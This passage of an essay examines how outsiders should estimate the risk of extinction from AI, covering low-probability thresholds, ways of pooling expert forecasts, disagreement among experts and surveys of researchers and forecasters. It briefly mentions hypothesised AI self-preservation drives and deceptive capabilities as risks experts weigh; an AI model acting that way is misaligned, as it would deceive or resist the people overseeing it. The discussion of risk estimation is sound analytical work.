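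A distribution's tails can also be so fat that it has no expected value. According to Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the evidence suggests that the value of humanity's future has such a distribution. If so, a theory that relies on expected value alone cannot rank any real option above another.

### Total risk and the difference one act makes

A 1 to 10 percent chance of a plane crash is too large to count as Pascalian. Surgeons discuss risks of that size with patients, and people insure their homes against fires, which are less likely than that in any given year. Price makes the same point about AI. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (Sotala, 2015) criticizes how people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument about low probabilities and huge stakes, when the original problem concerned far smaller probabilities.

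Lewis proposes that nobody should dismiss a risk of 1 in a million or more as Pascalian. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, but pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Lewis puts the rate of collisions with "planet killer" asteroids at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that someone is watching for them. People might still decide that such work costs too much, but they would have to show this by comparing its costs and benefits.

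The objection is stronger when applied to one person's effect on a large risk. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 5 percent and a safety programme would cut it to 4.5 percent. Suppose also that the programme employs 10,000 researchers who contribute equally, and a donor pays one ten-thousandth of one researcher's cost.

| Who acts | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved |
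|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | 1 in 200 | 40 million |
| One researcher | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| The donor | 1 in 20 billion | 0.4 |

A cutoff of 1 in a million implies that the government should fund the programme but that every researcher should regard their own work as worthless. That makes no sense, because the programme consists of their work. Voting raises the same difficulty. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is usually below 1 in a million, but the result affects millions of people.

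Lewis therefore suggests applying the cutoff to the combined effect of many similar acts. The researchers' work passes this test, since together they reduce the risk by 1 in 200. Paying Bostrom's mugger fails it, because even if all eight billion people on Earth met such a mugger and paid, the chance that any of them would receive the promised days would be less than 1 in a million.

The test is harder to apply to the mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), who wants a pint of beer. This mugger relies on the realistic but infinitesimal chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. Still, buying strangers more beer would not obviously improve that future on balance, and combining the purchases does not help if nobody can tell whether they do good or harm.

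The same question arises for AI precautions. The table assumes the programme works. If the whole programme had only a 1-in-a-trillion chance of making any difference, anyone paying for it would be close to Pascal's position, even though the danger was large.

One reader of Lewis's post argued that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. If good astronomical data showed that a new telescope had a 1-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, the reader would accept that number. The mugger's number is suspect because someone made it up, and it could be wrong by a factor of billions. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters but preferred to account for it by lowering the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then using the lower figure as usual. A 10 percent estimate based on a gut feeling might drop to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. That would weaken the case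 for an expensive precaution, but the estimate would still be at least 100 times Lewis's cutoff.

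## How far a worried minority should move an outsider's estimate

When experts disagree, an outsider has to combine their estimates into one probability before comparing it with an action threshold. Statisticians call this *pooling*, and the four views first disagree over how to do it. Depending on the method, the same ten opinions can give a risk of 5 percent or 0.2 percent.

### Two ways to pool ten estimates

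Suppose one expert in ten puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50 percent and the other nine put it at 0.1 percent. The plain average adds up the probabilities and divides by ten:

*(50% + 9 × 0.1%) ÷ 10 = 5.09%*

The other common method is the *geometric mean of odds*, which takes three steps:

1. Turn each probability into odds. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999.
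2. Multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root, which gives odds of about 1 to 500.
3. Turn the result back into a probability, about 0.2 percent.

In the earlier example, a crash that killed 200 passengers was a $2 billion loss. For a precaution that was sure to prevent the crash, an airline that used the plain average should pay up to about $102 million, and one that used the geometric mean should pay up to about $4 million. Both should pay $200,000 to search the plane, and neither should spend $200 million on grounding many aircraft. The two methods give different advice only when the action threshold is between 0.2 and 5.1 percent.

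They also respond differently when experts change their minds:

| Panel | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| One says 50%, nine say 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| The worried expert says 99% instead | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| The other nine say 0.001% instead | 5.0% | 0.003% |
| One of the nine says exactly zero | 5.1% | 0 |

The plain average depends mostly on the worried expert's estimate, while the geometric mean depends mostly on how confident the other nine are that there is no danger. If even one expert puts the probability at zero, the geometric mean is also zero, whatever the others estimate.

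When half of the experts put the risk at 10 percent or more, the plain average is at least 5 percent, as in the earlier example of 100 engineers. The geometric mean has no such minimum. If 50 experts say 10 percent and 50 say 1 in a million, the average is 5 percent but the geometric mean is about 1 in 3,000.

### What each method assumes

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the plain average. Suppose exactly one of the ten experts has a reliable way of estimating the risk and an outsider cannot tell which. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being the reliable one, so the outsider should give each estimate a tenth of the weight, which produces the plain average.

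The essay also shows that taking the geometric mean of the odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose a crash had exactly one of three possible causes, and each of three investigators gives 50 percent to a different cause and 25 percent to each of the other two. The plain average is one-third for each cause, which adds up to 100 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives each cause about 32.5 percent, which leaves more than 2 percent unaccounted for. Scaling the three figures up to total 100 percent would fix this, but then the estimate for one cause would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

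One reader replied with a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another reader described a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate how likely someone is to catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can give a good answer in both cases.

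The best argument for the geometric mean is its record. Readers of the essay reported that this method had beaten the plain average on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. One of them suggested, with a simulation as support, that when forecasters watch the same events, those who form their opinions later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, which the geometric mean weights more heavily. This is useful evidence about questions that get an answer, but weaker evidence about human extinction, because a forecaster may give an extreme answer there without knowing anything extra.

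In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg compare geometric pooling with plain averaging, and which works better depends on what people tell each other. Two people start with the same beliefs about a coin and watch different sets of 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. If they report how likely they think every possible bias of the coin is, geometric pooling gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That points in the right direction but is only half as strong as their combined evidence. Plain averaging does much worse, because it suggests that the coin is probably biased one way or the other. But if they report only the chance of heads on the next toss, the plain average comes close to the right answer. AI experts also usually report a single number, but they have no series of past catastrophes comparable to the tosses.

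Sometimes both methods are wrong. Suppose two engineers each start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a plane is faulty. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 25 percent. Both methods would give a combined estimate of 25 percent. But each piece of evidence tripled the odds, so together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50 percent. If the engineers had instead started at 50 percent and each come down to 25 percent, the combined estimate should be 10 percent.

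Anyone pooling expert opinions about AI therefore needs to know why the experts differ. If they disagree about whether one basic argument is sound, one camp is probably right and the plain average is the better choice. If the nine have examined something the tenth has not, their low estimates deserve more weight. When nobody can tell which is the case, an outsider can at least check whether a precaution would be worthwhile under both methods, as searching the plane is.

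### Why headcounts mislead

Both methods count every expert equally, as though each had formed an opinion independently. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether an outsider should side with the larger group, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. What matters is whether a second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In the earlier example, an engineer's alarm was 40 times as likely for a faulty plane as for a sound one, and it raised the probability of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to just under 4 percent. A second alarm could have very different effects:

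- If the second engineer always repeats the first, the probability stays at just under 4 percent.
- If the second engineer agrees 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 45 percent of the time when the first is wrong, it rises to about 7 percent.
- If the second engineer inspects the plane independently and is equally reliable, it rises to about 62 percent.

The second engineer can listen to the first and still add evidence. Goldman also counts an expert who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws in them and then agrees, because that expert might have caught a mistake. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group of imitators. Goldman argues, for example, that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, they would not deserve more belief.

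The philosopher David Coady disputes the general principle in *When experts disagree* (2006), arguing that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Imitation can provide some evidence when the imitators choose whom to follow. If a thousand well-informed people compared several gurus and all picked the same one, their choice would be some evidence of the guru's reliability. But an outsider would need to know that they had chosen carefully.

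Shared training can have much the same effect as imitation. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* gives the example of a dispute about whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford nearly all accepted that such statements exist, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the idea. Cohen could not believe this was a coincidence. The number of philosophers on each side was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. The number of researchers on each side of the AI risk debate is similarly weak evidence if they learned about the risk from the same few books, or learned to laugh at it in the same laboratories.

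Experts may also have chosen their field because they were already worried. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. On average, they put the chance of an out-of-control AI causing a catastrophe, if human-level AI were invented, at 23 percent. The 14 who called themselves experts gave an average of 39 percent, which implies about 15 percent for the rest. Bates suggests that only people who already found AI very worrying would take the trouble to become experts on its risks. If so, an outsider can infer little from the gap about what people learn by becoming experts. But studying the subject might also have made some of them more worried, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations. The sample was also tiny and made up of volunteers.

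Indifference can distort the count in the other direction. Many AI researchers have never studied the risk of extinction, and surveys suggest that many are unfamiliar with basic ideas about AI safety. Their low estimates may just be the ones they started with. Suppose that six of the nine unworried experts had never looked into the question. Leaving those six out raises the plain average from 5.1 to 12.6 percent and the geometric mean from 0.2 to almost 0.6 percent. But leaving out everyone who has not studied the subject would favor the worried side too much, because some of them may have looked at the case briefly and had good reasons for not reading further, as most astronomers do with astrology.

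A published estimate can also include other people's opinions. According to If Anyone Builds It, Hinton's independent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50 percent. Hinton has explained that his better-known range of 10 to 20 percent allows for colleagues who are less worried. An outsider who averages that lower figure with the colleagues' estimates counts their optimism twice. The independent figure is the right one to pool, even though the adjusted one may be a more sensible belief for Hinton.

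### Splitting the difference or weighing the evidence

Philosophers have debated adjustments like Hinton's at length, usually for *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. A well-known example by David Christensen, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns friends who split a restaurant bill. One calculates in their head that each person owes $43, and another, who has been just as reliable in the past, gets $45. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely. In *Epistemology of disagreement*, Christensen (2019) argues more generally that people should often be much less confident when other competent people disagree.

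In *Reflection and disagreement*, Adam Elga argues that people should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. Otherwise, Elga says, they could decide they were better judges than an adviser just by assuming that the adviser was wrong in most of their disagreements. Elga extends the view to advisers who are better or worse judges than the person they advise, so it also covers the usual case of a layperson listening to a specialist.

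Kelly objects that splitting the difference leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 30 percent, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70 and 90 percent. If they settle on 80 percent, they have treated their shared mistake as a reason for confidence. Kelly thinks they should weigh each other's opinions together with the original evidence. On this view, a mathematician who has found a correct proof should still become less certain of it if one colleague after another independently rejects it. With enough independent peers, their opinions can matter more than any one person's assessment of the evidence.

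The two positions have much the same implications for an outsider. Someone who knows little about AI has little evidence to weigh against the experts' opinions, so those opinions count heavily even on Kelly's view. The outsider can still reject an answer that cannot be right, such as, in Kelly's example, a diner's claim that each person owes $450 when the whole bill is less than that. An AI expert who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and a 5 percent chance within a century would be making a similarly obvious mistake, because the century includes those ten years.

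Averaging expert estimates can justify expensive precautions against a catastrophe, even though philosophers often treat meeting in the middle as a modest response because it usually means suspending judgement. If two equally credible experts put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent and 0.1 percent, the average is about 25 percent, which is higher than the threshold for many such precautions.

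Should the outsider try to judge the arguments instead? Soares and Yudkowsky recommend exactly that, and think the quality of the arguments mostly speaks for itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this approach as extremely unpromising for a layperson, because experts by definition have training that the layperson lacks. Goldman looks for indirect evidence, and lists five kinds:

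- how well the experts argue and answer each other
- how many other experts agree with them
- their qualifications and standing
- their interests and biases
- their past record

Several of these give limited help with AI. Both sides have distinguished members, and the number who agree means little unless they formed their views independently. Looking for bias works best when only one expert has a reason to mislead. Guerrero considers the harder and perhaps more common situation in which all the experts may have biases, or nobody knows which of them do. An AI company's employees, for instance, might gain both from making the technology seem powerful and from making it seem safe. The outsider is left with the experts' records and with how they handle objections, which a layperson can judge to some extent, for example by noticing when an expert ignores a question.

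### Gowers's change of mind

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, describes being moved by other people's concern in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). When Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in 2026, he immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then set up an institute for mathematicians who wanted to do the same, and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman. He says he agreed because he did not know how worried he should be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted many people to think about the risk.

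Until recently Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed, and that he had thought much less about AI than they had. He sorts arguments into layers. The first contains objections that occur to people straight away, the second the standard replies, and so on. It disheartens him when climate deniers repeat a first-layer objection whose answer anyone could find in seconds, and he concluded that his own objections to AI risk had also been first-layer. When he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument had been that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone. The recording never appeared. Gowers suspects this was partly because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

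Gowers responded to Tsimerman by starting to read about the subject rather than adopting Tsimerman's probability, and he says he is still far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. This is a sensible response to a colleague whose mathematical judgement he trusts but who is also new to AI safety. Because Tsimerman recruited Gowers, someone counting worried mathematicians should not treat the two as fully independent. Gowers's opinion adds to the evidence only to the extent that he has tested the arguments himself, which is Goldman's second route to independence.

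The essay also gives a reason not to treat indifference as strong evidence that the risk is small. Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he would feel obliged to do. If he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he did not know how he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to prevent it. Other people who have never looked into the risk may have the same motive, and their silence would then be no evidence of how large the risk is.

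### Minorities that reassure

Anyone who lets a worried minority raise their estimate should also be ready to let a minority who see no danger lower it. Some scientists kept disputing the link between smoking and cancer long after most of their colleagues had accepted it, and a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Other scientists have denied that human activity is warming the planet. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that some of the same people were involved in both disputes. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped R. J. Reynolds, another tobacco company, distribute $45 million for medical research, and later helped found an institute that challenged the evidence on warming.

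If the panel of ten is reversed, so that nine experts say 50 percent and one says 0.1 percent, the reassuring expert lowers the plain average only to 45 percent and the estimate from the geometric mean of the odds to 33 percent. A precaution with a threshold of 1 percent would still be well worth taking. Under the plain average, one worried expert in ten can therefore justify a precaution that one reassuring expert in ten cannot rule out. This happens because the threshold is low enough for a small weight on a high estimate to cross it, even though pessimists get no more trust than optimists.

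However, an outsider who relies on this arithmetic can still be misled by warnings made in bad faith. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. He had not disclosed payments from lawyers who hoped to sue the manufacturers, and *The Lancet* eventually retracted his paper.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a way to identify harmful dissent in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They were concerned with damage to science itself, as when climate scientists have to spend their time answering baseless objections or understate their findings for fear of attack. They argue that dissent is harmful if it meets four conditions:

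- Wrongly rejecting the disputed hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates the established standards of the field.
- The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as needless regulation, and protect them at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

The tobacco campaign fits all four conditions. People who dismiss the danger from AI are harder to classify. The consequences could be severe if they are wrong, but AI safety has few established standards to violate, and LeCun and Ng broke none merely by disagreeing. The condition about who bears the risk fits only some disasters. Extinction would kill the owners of AI companies along with everyone else, but a smaller catastrophe might mostly harm other people.

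The conditions can identify harmful reassurance, but they were not designed to identify harmful warnings. People who warn about AI do not meet the condition about producers, because they would rather burden the companies than endanger the public. Wakefield did not meet it either, yet his warning led parents to refuse a vaccine that would have protected their children.

The conditions also concern the damage that dissent does, which is separate from whether the dissenters are right. An outsider who discounted reassurance because a mistake would be disastrous, and then used a low action threshold, would be counting the severity of the catastrophe twice. The condition about standards is the most useful for estimating a probability. If a company designs its studies to find no harm whether or not its product is dangerous, a reassuring result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does an alarm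 from engineers who would raise one whatever the state of the aircraft. Oreskes and Conway also point out that Seitz and his allies did almost no original research on the questions they disputed, and an outsider can check whether either side has done such research.

### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Soares and Yudkowsky think that the split among AI experts is informative. They write that about 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. But of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Soares and Yudkowsky say that experts in a mature technical field do not normally disagree this much about how a machine will behave.

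They acknowledge that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because building one required a detailed understanding of it. They argue that AI is different because companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker than it looks. The physicists would have agreed about how bad a nuclear war would be, but not about how likely it was. Likewise, LeCun would presumably agree that a superintelligence that set out to kill everyone would be a catastrophe. Physicists also disagreed sharply about policy, but this did not mean that nuclear physics was immature. In 1949 a committee chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, while Edward Teller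 pushed for one.

Mature fields can also have disputes about explanation. People still argue about how best to explain in plain language how a wing produces lift, but passengers board planes because engineers have tested them and millions of flights have landed safely. AI has no comparable track record for systems more capable than people. This lack of a track record is better evidence that the field is immature than the disagreement among three prize-winners is, and it would remain even if all three agreed.

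The field's immaturity also weakens both sides' estimates. If nobody understands these systems well, an expert who says 0.1 percent and one who says 50 percent both have less reason to be confident. Soares and Yudkowsky claim only that the disagreement fits their picture of AI better than it fits a mature field, and that it is no evidence that things are fine. Both claims are reasonable. An outsider who accepts them should distrust very low estimates in particular because, as Ord and colleagues argued, a figure of 0.1 percent can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points but too low by far more.

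## What AI researchers say about extinction and how well they forecast

An outsider who wants to pool expert opinions about AI usually has to rely on surveys. Different surveys ask researchers how fast companies should build AI, what worries them most, or how likely extinction is. People often quote the answer to one of these questions as though it answered another.

### How fast to build and what to worry about

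Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Favouring this policy does not imply any particular p(doom), since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could want a slowdown, and so could one who mainly fears unemployment. The figure also combines people who want a brief delay with people who want a halt. It deserves little weight without the sample size, the response rate and the exact question, all of which have mattered a great deal in earlier surveys.

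Those surveys found a similar split. In one, covered by Tech Brew (2025), 29 percent of researchers supported developing AI as quickly as possible and about four in ten opposed doing so. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when people should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 42 percent chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7 percent chose never.

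In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They include senior figures such as Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Only people who agree with a statement sign it, so the number of signatures does not show what share of employees agree. The statement does not mention extinction or call for an immediate slowdown.

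A team at University College London asked researchers an open question about what worried them most. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 people in over 90 countries took part, and extinction was not their main worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 3 percent named existential risk.

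The headline overstates the result because each person could name only one worry. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The London team valued the answers as evidence of what concerns researchers, not as predictions.

### Catastrophe in the Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did ask for probabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 percent or more, assuming that companies and governments took no new AI-specific precautions.

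"Catastrophic" had a much lower threshold here than in the extinction surveys. It meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths would be about 1 in 8,000 people alive today. The financial threshold is lower still, because a million deaths valued at $10 million each would be a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times as much as $100 billion. An expert who expected a series of cyberattacks costing more than $100 billion could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without fearing extinction.

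The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The panel still put this risk above 10 percent if people adopted pragmatic safety measures. By these estimates, the measures would remove at most slightly more than half of the risk, so *r* in the formula for the action threshold would be at most about 0.53.

The 21.5 percent average has a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it would be narrow even if all of them were wrong in the same way. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

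Of the 826 people invited through channels that could be tracked, 163 (20 percent) completed the study. Of the whole panel, 214 finished all three rounds. Because the experts read one another's reasons, their final answers are also less independent than 272 separate estimates would be.

### Unfamiliarity and low concern

Field emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts disagree. Most of those he contacted had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 people (10 percent) answered. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

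The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, and thought future systems would have no goals of their own. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group was less familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. (Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of the idea at 21 percent, but this appears to be the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

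Field concludes that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with these ideas, and suggests that teaching the basic concepts would improve the debate. Like Bates's survey, this one cannot show whether experts learned about the ideas before or after they became worried. The ten safety researchers in the sample may also account for part of the link between familiarity and concern, because they were both the most familiar with the concepts and by far the most concerned. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They knew slightly less than the others, however, about ordinary machine learning.

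Professional caution may also keep some estimates low. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic researcher's account of an AI safety event that October, earlier generations damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. In the "AI winters" that followed, academics learned to prefer rigorous results to speculation. According to the same account, some researchers now expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, yet seem to live as before. A 1 percent estimate from someone trained to avoid speculation may partly reflect that training.

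### The question behind "half say 10 percent"

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17 percent) replied. In 2023 it added four publication venues, and 2,778 people replied, about 15 percent of those contacted.

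Both surveys asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but gave different respondents different versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% |

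The claim that Harari and colleagues paired with the plane analogy matches the 2022 survey question about control. Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in a 2023 essay, *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?*, and found that only 162 people had answered that question, so about 81 people gave a figure of 10 percent or more.

The small number of answers is a limited problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group chose at random who would see each question, so those who answered one version are an unbiased sample of everyone who took the survey. With 162 answers, the margin of error for a share of one-half is about 8 percentage points. A separate 2022 question asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI. About 48 percent of them gave at least 10 percent to "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction,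 so "half say 10 percent" does not depend on the control question alone. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent to an outcome that bad, depending on the question.

The survey's respondents are only loosely comparable to the plane's engineers. Harari and colleagues' passenger hears from the people who built the plane, whereas AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published conference papers, many of whom have never worked on a frontier model. The survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

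### How wording and selection change the answers

The medians of 5 and 10 percent are hard to reconcile. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random samples of the same respondents and should have given consistent answers. Mentioning loss of control probably made a disaster easier to imagine.

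Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will reach human level. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some people when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the median answers were 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, cites this 69-year gap as a framing effect and adds that the median for the task question had been 2060 only a year earlier.

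These results are a good reason to ignore the difference between 5 and 10 percent, but a weaker reason to ignore the surveys altogether, since no version of the extinction question produced a median close to 0.1 percent or 50 percent. Any of the medians would be high enough to justify a precaution that is worth taking at a risk of 1 in 1,000.

Who chose to respond could affect the answers more than how the questions were worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the 2023 survey was biased towards an alarmist view. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of about 20,000 people invited, declined because so many of the questions seemed to him to assume that view. AI Impacts points out that 97 percent of respondents shown one type of extinction question answered it, as did 95 percent of those shown the other, which answers a separate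 criticism that most respondents skipped these questions. These rates don't cover people who, like Dietterich, never started the survey.

Suppose 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction and 85 percent of the people contacted did not reply. If none of the nonrespondents would have given such a high figure, the share among everyone contacted would be about 6 percent. If all of them would have, it would be about 91 percent. The true share is very unlikely to be near either end, but sending ten times as many invitations would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

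Groups that people join because of their views give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience, answering an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before hearing the speakers, gave a mean of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. Among 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security, most of them leading figures in AI safety, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent.

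*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 AI models built by 33 developers. The 10 percent figure is twice the researchers' median on the same wording, but the models were trained on text that people wrote, probably including articles about these surveys. For an outsider counting opinions, the models are therefore closer to Goldman's followers of a guru than to 241 independent experts.

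### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 169 people four months to make forecasts, write down their reasons and argue, whereas surveys usually collect quick answers that nobody has to defend. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments.

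The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would be about 800 million people, or 800 times the number of deaths in the Delphi study's definition. These were the median forecasts for the period to 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
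|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts' figures for AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons come from specialists in each risk. The 6 percent covers every cause, though people sometimes quote it as a forecast about AI. The tournament's figure for AI alone is 3 percent. That figure also covers a narrower event than the AI Impacts question, because it leaves out disempowerment and anything after 2100.

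Neither group changed the other's forecasts much, despite months of argument and the rewards organisers offered for persuasive reasoning. The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are weak evidence of how participants would judge current systems.

### What discussion changed between 22 people

The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group and a single topic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe this exercise as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They had 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discuss AI risk for eight weeks.

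The concerned group and the sceptics estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy would stay tiny for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate, but that group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

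Ignorance could not account for the sceptics' low figure, because they had now spent weeks on the subject and could describe the other side's arguments. Different views of how powerful AI would become could not explain the gap either, since both groups put the chance of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities by 2100 at around 90 percent. For a much wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

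The remaining disagreement was about how quickly things go wrong and who has to prove what. The sceptics thought extinction within decades was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, and they expected people to react to warning signs. The concerned group thought creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. This disagreement over the burden of proof, which also divides Price and the sceptics of p(doom), helps explain why eight more weeks of information had so little effect.

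### Whether experts are pessimistic about everything

An outsider choosing between 3 percent and 0.38 percent needs a reason to trust one group more. The economist Matt Clancy offers one in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), where he examines whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. His answer depends heavily on whether he uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters', and he gives more weight to the superforecasters.

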